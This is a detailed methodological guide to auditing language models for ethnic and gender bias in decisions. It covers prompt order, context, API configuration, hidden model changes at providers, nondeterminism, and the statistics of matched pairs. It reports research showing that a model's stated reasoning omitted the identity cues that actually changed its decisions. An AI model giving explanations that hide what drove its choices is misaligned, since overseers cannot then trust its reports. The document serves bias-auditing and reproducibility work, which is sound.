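The order of the options in a question can change a model's answers, just as the people in it can. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) gave questions with fixed options to models, most of them built to return a decision with a probability instead of text. Swapping two of the three options changed between 0% and 72.6% of the answers, depending on the model. In another test, the models had to say whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. One model scored 1.00 when the stereotypical sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second. The model was simply answering "yes", but a test with only one order would have suggested that it recognized stereotypes either perfectly or not at all.

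Balancing the order of applicants removes the effect of position from the average gap, but an applicant whom a company lists last is still at a disadvantage. If the company lists applicants alphabetically, position may even produce an ethnic gap, because common surnames differ between groups.

### Choosing between two people

Rozado's experiment covered 12 decisions that benefit the chosen person and 12 that harm them, such as layoffs and evictions. Each prompt contained two different documents, for example two university application letters, with a name and a stated ethnicity above each. Rozado gave the model every pair twice, swapping the identities between the documents.

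In the favourable decisions, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than other candidates. The effect was tiny (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.035), and most individual models showed no significant difference. It disappeared when Rozado removed the stated ethnicity and left only the names. The label may have caused the difference, or the names, taken from lists of common names, may have been too weak a cue. The unfavourable decisions showed no significant ethnic differences, so an audit limited to dismissals would have missed the small effect in promotions and loans.

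Forced choice, then, does not generally turn models against minorities. Lukk's rankings put Asian claimants slightly lower, while Rozado's choices slightly disfavoured White candidates.

The clearest comparison between choosing and rating concerns gender. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), Rozado gave 22 models the same CVs in pairs and singly. In pairs, the models chose the candidate with a female name 56.9% of the time, and every model significantly favoured women. When the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible (d = 0.09), and no model showed a significant difference. Because the paired CVs were closely matched in quality, a slight preference could settle many of the choices.

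An auditor can allow ties instead of forcing the model to choose. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) allowed ties in a study of 18 models and counted each one as half a win. However, it compared each résumé that signalled ethnicity through languages and activities with a neutral one that had no section for these, so a win could reflect the extra information as well as the ethnicity it suggested.

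### Adding a realistic employer

Auditors can also vary the information around a question. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple job context, the gaps between Black and White applicants were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

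With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points in yes-or-no answers. For Mistral Small, which anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those passages. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also led to gaps in favour of Black applicants.

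The added details also made some models much stricter, which may explain part of the change. The four downloadable models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the simple version, leaving little room for a gap. In the realistic version, Mistral accepted only 40% and Gemma 3 12B 54%. Strictness doesn't fully explain the change, since Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no hiring gap at an acceptance rate of 56%, although they used newer models and different applications.

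Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) partially replicated Karvonen and Marks's result in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested seven models on the same résumés, and five favoured Black applicants by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. This supports the direction of the earlier result but does not test the effect of context, because they did not compare a simple prompt with a realistic one.

Context may also matter less for ratings. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit of 11 models that gave slightly higher ratings to women and minorities. That result held when the researchers changed the employer's district from diverse to predominantly White.

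### Wording and room to explain

Rewording a question without changing its meaning made no detectable difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings, but a mistake nearly led them to report one. Under one paraphrase, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants. This happened because the schedule for this smaller experiment paired Black names with weaker applications, whose ratings averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications paired with White names. When the researchers gave every group the same applications, the gap shrank to about 0.01. Any audit that reruns only some of its prompts needs to check that the groups still match.

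A few words that add a criterion to the prompt can strongly affect an allocation. Lukk's models gave $165 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause than to people who had contributed to it. When the instructions told the models to consider who was "most deserving of support", the difference rose to $381. Both figures compare people by the cause of their hardship, not by ethnicity.

Letting the model reason before it answers has mixed effects. In the experiment with Meta's description, one or two sentences of reasoning removed the measurable ethnic gap in all three commercial models. The gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added that only the top 10% of applicants should get an interview. Because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this test, they replaced it with an older version. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black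 applicants in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. But Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation did not consistently reduce differences between groups and increased them for some models.

A model's explanation of its decision may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams on the stated grounds that her technical skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

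Longer free-text answers are harder to compare with short ones because tests of the two usually differ in content as well. *HALF* gives Llama 3.1 8B a fairness score of 0.38 on a multiple-choice test of stereotypes and 0.78 on an open-ended writing test, where higher is better. The tests use different material and measures, so the scores do not show how much of the difference comes from the form of the answer. To find out, an auditor would have to give the model the same case twice, asking once for a one-word decision and once for written advice, and compare the recommendations.

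## Running an audit through an API so that it can be repeated

An audit tests a *configuration*, meaning the model and everything else that affects its answers, such as the system prompt, temperature, reasoning setting, provider and numerical precision (how many bits the computer uses for each of the model's numbers). A second auditor who changes any of these may get different answers to the same prompts.

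Young and Matthews gave the same medical cases to two copies of Gemma 3 12B. They ran a 4-bit copy on their own computer and used a 16-bit copy through an API. The copies rated pain almost identically, but the API copy recommended the higher opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often. Precision may not be the only reason, because the provider, software and prompt template also differed. The differences between patient groups did not change detectably between the copies.

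### The API and the app

Most people use a chatbot through an app or a website, where the company adds its own system prompt and may also add stored memories, filters, and a router that chooses a model for each message. An API request normally contains only what the auditor puts in it, so an API audit does not directly test what these users see.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers people got in their own chatbot accounts with answers from the API. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into the chatbot and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API to the models the participants had used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

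For all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, answers varied more in the apps than through the API. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers but in 35% of the answers from users' accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. Answers to two multiple-choice questions about medicine also varied more in the apps, although the researchers had chosen questions on which the API answers already varied.

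Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalisation, but their experiment cannot separate personalisation from the other things an app adds, such as its system prompt. They also measured how varied the answers were, and more variety does not imply a gap between Black and White users. Even comparing those two groups would not be a matched test, because real users also differ in their past conversations, location and much else.

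The researchers also tried to imitate personalisation through the API by placing either a real conversation from a public collection or a short description of an invented user before each question. The descriptions tended to produce the most varied recommendations, more varied even than those real users received. On 23% of 514 test questions, GPT-4o mini gave ten simulated users with past conversations at least one answer that was missing from ten ordinary API answers. Some of these new answers would have appeared by chance, since two sets of ten ordinary answers also differ.

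An auditor studying the app can therefore add a realistic memory line or conversation to the API prompts, then check a small sample in real accounts. The sample has to be small because people do the copying by hand. Wang and colleagues limited their survey to 13 prompts after participants in a pilot dropped out of longer ones.

The app can also change while the model stays the same. On three occasions in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

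### What can change behind a model's name

A model's name in an API request may be an *alias*, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, or a *snapshot*, which identifies one dated version. For example, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot. An auditor who uses an alias may not know which version produced the responses. Even with a snapshot, results may change because the provider controls the software and hardware that run the model.

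| What may happen unseen | Effect on an audit | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new snapshot | The same name refers to a different model | Request a dated snapshot |
| The provider retires a snapshot | Nobody can send the prompts to it again | Save every answer in full |
| A reseller switches to another provider | Software and precision may change partway through | Name one provider and turn off fallback |
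| The provider lowers the precision | Some answers change | Fix the precision, or record that it is unknown |
| The provider ignores the seed | Matched prompts do not share the same random draws | Send the same prompt and seed several times |
| Reasoning stays on when the auditor turns it off | The audit tests a different setting | Check each response for reasoning tokens |

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report an extreme case of a provider changing the model behind a name. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. The company announced this in its public changelog, but a program that kept sending requests to the old name would have continued to receive answers from the new model.

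Faults can also affect only some requests. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Most such changes have no public record. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 *endpoints* (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour, for more than four months in total. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but flagged one in a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

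Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. If every endpoint changed at that rate, the chance of a change during a three-day audit would be less than 1%, but the chance of at least one change before the audit was repeated a year later would be 58%. The rate varied greatly between providers, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Resellers add another source of variation. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to dozens of providers, and several may offer the same model at different precisions. If the first provider is busy, OpenRouter may send the request to another unless the auditor forbids it. Some resellers are less open about what they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers and found that the models one of them sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official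 models' answers.

Caching, the reuse of stored answers, is a particular danger for matched prompts. In 2024, the provider Fireworks AI disclosed that it used "semantic caching", which can return a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one. Matched prompts may differ only in a name, so a prompt about Jamal could return the answer the model wrote for Greg. The audit would then find no gap, even if the model would have answered the two prompts differently.

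Reasoning settings may not work as requested either. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted all five of their models to answer without reasoning first. The endpoint for Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected that setting, so they used the lowest available level, and the model still produced an average of 327 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per request. The provider of Kimi K3 added reasoning whenever the researchers required the model to answer through a software function, so they made the function optional. They kept both exceptions the same for all applicants, which protects comparisons between groups within a model but not comparisons between models.

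### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different answers, because the probabilities the model assigns to the next token can vary slightly between identical requests.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an example:

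(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer loses the 0.1 because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token, usually with much smaller rounding errors. These errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because a tiny change can then put the other token first, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

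The company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that identical prompts can give different results mainly because the load on the provider's servers varies. A provider processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the model at that moment. The company disputes the common explanation that the main cause is processors working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order. It also published code intended to make the result independent of the batch size.

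Recent measurements support the distinction between a model on the auditor's own computer and one on a busy server. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same medical cases to models five times at temperature 0. Three of the four models they ran locally gave the same decision every time they saw a case. The fourth, Phi-3 Mini, still varied in its decisions, though 89% less often than at its default temperature. The decisions of a model they reached through a provider also varied.

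Chauvin and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that produce more than one answer at temperature 0. They sent up to 2,000 single-token prompts, three times each, to each of 131 endpoints and found at least one such prompt for 78% of the endpoints. Most of these endpoints therefore do not give repeatable answers to every prompt. The 78% is not the share of ordinary prompts with unstable answers, because the study was looking for near-ties.

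A fixed seed has the same weakness, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Young and Matthews tested indirectly whether seeds helped. They compared how often the decision differed between two prompts with different patient identities, with and without a shared seed. If the seed works, decisions should differ less often when the prompts share it. They saw no such benefit in 11 of the 22 configurations that received a seed. The provider may have ignored the seed, or the two answers may have diverged early, so that the same draws then selected different words. Young and Matthews did not run the more direct test of sending an identical prompt and seed several times.

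Random variation of this kind does not favour any group if every group faces the same conditions. Suppose an auditor sends all the prompts with White names on Monday and all those with Black names on Tuesday. If the provider changes the model on Monday night, the effect of that change will look like an ethnic gap. The auditor should therefore send matched prompts close together in time and in random order.

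### A procedure for collecting the answers

Young and Matthews, who collected 58,080 answers for their audit of pain treatment, documented their procedure in unusual detail. They sent each request as a single user message without a system prompt. For models they reached through OpenRouter, they named one provider and turned off fallback routing. They also required the provider to support every setting they sent, so that the request failed if it did not. By default, a provider might have ignored the seed and answered without reporting an error.

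They could not apply the same settings everywhere:

| Setting | What they aimed for | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | One fixed level, preferably 8 or 16 bits for API models | GLM-4.6 was available only at 4 bits with the other settings they needed; companies did not disclose the precision of GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Beam |
| Seed | The same seed for every identity in a comparison | Google's service did not accept one for Claude Haiku 4.5; Beam ignored it |
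| Reasoning | Off and on, or low and high, for the same weights | Beam returned reasoning even with the setting off |

For the two models without a working seed, the study treated the repeats as independent samples, which requires more repeats to reach the same precision.

Their program wrote each response to disk before trying to extract the decision from it, because an extraction program can contain errors. If it stores only "no opioid" when the model wrote "no, an opioid is appropriate", nobody can correct the mistake later. For API models, each record contained the exact request, the complete response, the technical headers, and the start time and duration of every attempt. They left out only the API key, which works like a password. They introduced this full record partway through, so they set aside the API answers they already had and collected them again.

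If a connection failed, the program tried up to three more times, waiting longer before each attempt. It logged requests that failed every time and sent them again in the next run. A separate script moved damaged or incomplete records to another folder without deleting them. The program checked the total cost before each request to stay within a limit of $15, later raised to $16.

Seventy answers were unusable, all from models with reasoning on or at high effort. In 46 of these cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had used its whole allowance of 6,000 tokens on reasoning. Like refusals, such failures can distort the gap if one group has more of them, so the auditor should count them by group. Young and Matthews tested for this and found no sign that failures were spread unevenly across the eight patient identities, but with so few failures, the test would have detected only a large imbalance.

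Audits of local models need similar records. While one model was running on the researchers' computer, another job took up part of the graphics memory, so for 21 of 50 cases a third of the model ran on the slower main processor. Each token in those cases took 176 milliseconds to generate instead of the usual 27. The researchers had saved the timings, so they could identify the affected cases. They had also reloaded the model only between cases, so the prompts for all eight identities in each case ran on the same hardware.

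The analysis needs to be repeatable too. Young and Matthews estimated some p-values by random simulation, using one stream of random numbers for all comparisons. When they added another model, the draws for the existing models changed, and one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 although its data were the same. A null result could therefore have become "significant" merely because of which other models were in the file. They then gave each comparison its own fixed seed and increased the number of simulations.

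### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

An auditor can test for unseen changes by comparing answers from two times or two providers. Single answers are no use for this, because they vary anyway. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from a reference, such as the weights the developer published or the same endpoint last month, and the other from the endpoint under test. The distance between the sets is:

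distance = S(1,1) + S(2,2) − 2 × S(1,2)

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. S(1,1) is the average similarity between two answers in the first set, S(2,2) is the same for the second set, and S(1,2) is the average similarity between an answer from one set and an answer from the other. In an invented example, answers of 50 tokens match at 20 positions on average within each set but at only 15 across the sets, so the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. To check whether chance could produce a distance this large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets many times and counts how often the distance is at least 10.

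With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations to a model, including lower precision and hidden watermarks in the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, which give very similar answers. Each check of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Prompts about programming and general instructions exposed more differences than prompts to continue a Wikipedia article, so an endpoint that passes on one kind of text may fail on another.

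Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent only the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. By averaging these probabilities over several requests, they detected changes as small as a single step of further training. The method requires the provider to disclose token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter did.

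The 2026 method needs only the text of the model's answer. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie. If a prompt that once produced "A" and "B" equally often now always produces "A", something has probably changed.

However, if an unchanged model is equally likely to return either of two tokens, three requests will all give the same token a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over five prompts and, when monitoring real endpoints, counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They found such changes in 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days, including the redirected Mistral model.

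The table shows how well each test detects small changes. The score (AUC) is the chance that the test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | What the auditor needs from the provider | Score | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of longer answers | 0.67 | $146 |
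| Probabilities of one token | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | Text of one token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later comparison that included more models, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. Most audits last days and need only a few checks, so even the most expensive test is affordable.

These tests can show that two sets of answers differ, but not all of them identify the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the fact that models don't pick random numbers evenly, and that different models favour different numbers. By comparing an endpoint's one-token answers with those of many known models, an auditor can estimate which family the endpoint's model belongs to and whether it is the one the provider advertises.

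Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass covers only the prompts in the sample and does not certify that the provider serves the right model. A failure does not show that the gap between groups has changed, as the two copies of Gemma illustrate. The most useful check for a bias audit is to repeat some of its own prompts at the start, middle and end, and apply one of these tests to the answers.

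### Access and protection for auditors

Outside auditors depend on the providers they are testing. A provider could evade a test by recognising the letter "x" and treating it specially, although Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk detection and damage its reputation. Ordinary product decisions can also block a test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there, though they still worked through OpenAI's own API.

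Wang and colleagues want companies to explain how their personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with similar characteristics. With such profiles, an auditor could change only the user's ethnicity within a realistic history. At present, auditors have to guess what a typical memory contains.

An API provider's terms of service may restrict automated requests or attempts to get around safeguards, and the provider can end an audit halfway by suspending the account. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor", in which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. Asking ordinary questions about salaries under different names is less likely to break a rule than trying to obtain dangerous instructions, but the auditor should still read the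 terms first and save a dated copy.

### What to publish

Anyone who wants to repeat an audit or check its conclusions needs the following:

- **Prompts:** every prompt in full, with the names or other cues, the control arms and the order of sending.
- **Configuration:** the model's exact identifier, the provider, precision, system prompt, temperature, seed, reasoning setting and output limit. The auditor should also list settings that the provider ignored or did not disclose.
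- **Answers:** the complete request and response for each prompt, with the time, including failures and repeated attempts. API keys and personal data must come out first.
- **Failures:** the number of refusals and unusable answers for each group, and how the analysis treated them.
- **Checks:** the answers to repeated prompts and the results of any test for a change in the model.
- **Code and plan:** the programs that sent, scored and analysed the prompts, with their random seeds. A dated plan shows which comparisons the auditor chose before seeing the answers.

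Young and Matthews published nearly all of this, including the saved exchanges, the provider and precision for each model, and a record of their spending. The API answers in their analysis cost $14.68, so another team could afford to repeat the whole collection. They did not register a plan in advance, and they disclose that they looked at interim results while testing their analysis program.

If a provider has retired the model, a reader with the saved answers can still rescore them or look for errors, but cannot ask the model new questions. With an open-weight model, anyone who keeps the weights can run the same model years later, add names or a missing control arm, and read the exact probability of each answer. The weights also provide a fixed reference for testing commercial endpoints, so it makes sense to include at least one open-weight model in an audit of commercial chatbots.

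The weights file alone does not determine how a model is run. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tests how much the choice of software matters by running the same five open-weight models on five popular programs, including vLLM and Ollama, and comparing each with a reference program. An auditor who publishes results for open weights should therefore also state the software version, hardware and precision, or supply a software package that fixes as many of these as possible.

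## Telling a group difference from random variation

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so different decisions for Greg and Jamal do not by themselves show that the name affected the decisions. The auditor first needs to know how often a decision changes when the prompt stays the same, a rate called the *instability floor*.

### How often decisions change on their own

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a model's medical decisions differ through random variation alone. They used 16 invented patients, and each model made six yes-or-no decisions per case, in stages from triage to the final notes. They ran every case ten times on their main model, which their software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same patient description each time. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so comparing each decision across every pair gave 4,320 comparisons. The two runs disagreed in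 374 of them, or 8.7%.

| Decision | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Move the patient to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient to another service | 7.5% |
| Classify the case as urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit the patient to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution about controlled substances | 17.9% |

Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, the two smallest models whose size is public. Llama 3.1 8B's answer on urgency differed from its earlier one in 43.9% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. An auditor therefore cannot use a floor measured for another model or decision.

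A high noise floor can also be a sign that the question is badly defined. The models received no criteria for when to advise caution about controlled substances, so they may have applied different criteria in different runs. The floor also depends on which cases are used. The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all of its instability came from the other 21.

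A small pilot by the same researchers shows how easily someone could mistake this instability for bias. With four cases and six decisions, changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. Sending the reference description again, unchanged, altered 5 of 24. (The researchers later found that one prompt for the reference patient had different wording, so neither figure is reliable.)

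Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the noise, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer. A change of name that lowers the probability of "yes" from 52% to 48% therefore changes the decision every time, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% never does. Taking a majority vote over five answers has a similar drawback, and it removed only 39% of the main model's floor. For one-word answers without reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability of the word itself if the provider discloses it.

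### What a flip rate can show

The *flip rate* is the share of matched pairs in which the decision differs. Many audits report it as a measure of bias, but it is hard to interpret without the floor. Let p(A) be the probability that the model says "yes" to a request with cue A, and p(B) the same for cue B. Two separate answers to the same prompt differ when one is "yes" and the other "no", which can happen in either order:

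floor(A) = 2 × p(A) × [1 − p(A)]

For one answer under each cue, the expected flip rate is:

flip rate = p(A) × [1 − p(B)] + p(B) × [1 − p(A)]

Subtracting the average of the two floors from the flip rate leaves p(A)² + p(B)² − 2 × p(A) × p(B), which is the square of the difference between the probabilities. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore write the relation as:

flip rate = ½ × [floor(A) + floor(B)] + δ², where δ = p(B) − p(A)

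Suppose the model says "yes" to 50% of requests with cue A and 60% with cue B. The floors, which are the flip rates between repeated runs with the same cue, are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49. The difference δ is 0.10, so δ² is 0.01 and the flip rate between cues is 0.50. A gap of ten percentage points, three times the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, raises the flip rate by only one percentage point.

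An auditor would need nearly 20,000 pairs to reliably tell a flip rate of 0.50 from the 0.49 expected from random variation alone, even if that floor were known exactly. About 380 pairs would be enough to detect the ten-point gap between the groups' shares of "yes" answers by subtracting one share from the other.

The auditor also has to measure the floor, the rate at which two runs of an identical prompt give different decisions, under both cues. If the probability of a given decision is 0.7 under the first cue and 0.8 under the second, the floor for the first cue is 0.42, but the flip rate between the cues is only 0.38. An auditor who measured only the first floor would seem to find that changing the cue alters the decision less often than repeating the prompt does, even though the cue has a real effect.

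### Testing the direction

If the cue has no effect, a pair in which only the White applicant gets a "yes" is as likely as one in which only the Black applicant does. *McNemar's test* checks whether the observed pairs are too lopsided for that. It uses only the *discordant* pairs, those with two different decisions. With b pairs in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

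A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is 510² / 1,396, or about 186. If each discordant pair were equally likely to go in either direction, each count would be about 698, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is almost 14 standard deviations above 698.

The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the gap, which is 2.12 percentage points. With the same rates but only 100 pairs, the counts would be about 4 and 2, and the statistic would be 0.67.

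Several versions of the test exist, and the choice matters in small audits. If eight pairs are discordant and split 7 to 1, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact version gives 0.070. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was too cautious, with a false-alarm rate that rarely exceeded 3% when the target was 5%. The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the example, it gives 0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039.

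Bellibatlu and colleagues used probabilities based on their main model to simulate how often the exact test would detect a ten-point effect with one answer per prompt.

| Cases | Same direction in every case | Up in half the cases, down in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

As the last column shows, the main weakness of testing direction is that opposite effects cancel out. A model that favoured Black applicants for some jobs and White applicants for others could pass the test. To find such a pattern, the auditor can test each type of job separately, or collect many answers for each case under both cues.

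### Sharing a seed

An auditor can reduce the noise by using the same seed for both prompts in a pair. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, explain why this works:

variance with separate seeds = variance with a shared seed + 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the same random draws tend to push both answers in the same direction. For example, suppose the seed fixes a number between 0 and 1, and the model says "yes" whenever that number is below its probability of "yes". If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the answers differ only when the number falls between them. The flip rate is then 10%, compared with 50% for independent draws, and every flip goes in the same direction, so the auditor needs about 70 pairs instead of 380. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same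 questions, sharing the seed reduced the number of answers they needed by up to 75%, but they did not test different personas on one model.

In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews compared the effect of changing the patient's identity with the effect of changing the random seed. When they sent Ministral 3 14B an identical prompt with a new seed, its pain rating differed in 50.5% of pairs. When they changed both the identity and the seed, the rating differed in 50.4% of pairs. When they changed only the identity, it differed in 10.1%.

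The formula for the flip rate assumes separate draws, so it does not apply to pairs with a shared seed. Comparing the 10.1% flip rate for shared-seed pairs with the 50.5% for separate draws would wrongly suggest that changing the patient's identity made the model more consistent. The benefit of sharing a seed disappeared in every configuration with reasoning on or at high effort.

### What counts as one observation

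Sending one prompt a thousand times gives a precise result for that prompt but no information about other cases. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for comparing two cues on the same model:

standard error of the gap = √{ [ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K] / n }

Here n is the number of cases, K is the number of answers to each prompt, σ²(A) and σ²(B) are the variances between answers to the same prompt, and ω² is the variance of the true gap across cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation between answers prediction noise and variation between cases data noise. Repeating prompts reduces the error from prediction noise but not the error from data noise.

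In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, an evaluation with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points. Collecting ten answers per question lowers this minimum to 7.5 points. Using the same number of requests to ask ten times as many questions once each would lower it to 4.2 points.

Treating repeated answers as independent observations makes a result look more precise than it is. When Miller accounted for related questions in three real evaluations, the standard errors grew by factors of 1.1 to 3.05. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

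The auditor can average the answers for each group within a case and treat the difference between those averages as one observation. To calculate a *bootstrap* interval, the auditor draws cases at random from the audit, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and then calculates the gap between the groups. After repeating this thousands of times, the auditor takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

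Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job posting, so they drew whole postings rather than individual pairs. Their interval for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from 1.82 to 2.43 percentage points. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval, so the grouping made no practical difference in that audit.

Names need the same treatment as cases. In the first of two studies by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. The audit used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, the other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only Greg Baker, it would have appeared to show a general bias against White men. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it could itself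 be noise.

Suppose individual names within a group typically shift the rating by 0.1 points. With two names per group, the gap between groups then has a standard error of at least 0.1 points, however many cases and repeats the auditor adds. With 20 names per group, the minimum falls to about 0.03 points.

### Many comparisons and null results

The more comparisons an audit makes, the more false alarms it is likely to produce. *Holm's correction* limits the chance of getting any. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With seven comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/7, the next at most 0.05/6, and so on. The auditor stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

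The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Among m comparisons, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then reports the comparisons with the k smallest p-values as findings. Both methods work only if the auditor includes every comparison, not just the interesting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating models, does this by default when it compares several models.

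The minimum detectable effect, which an auditor should report with any null result, has a simple formula. For a threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detection:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × s / √n

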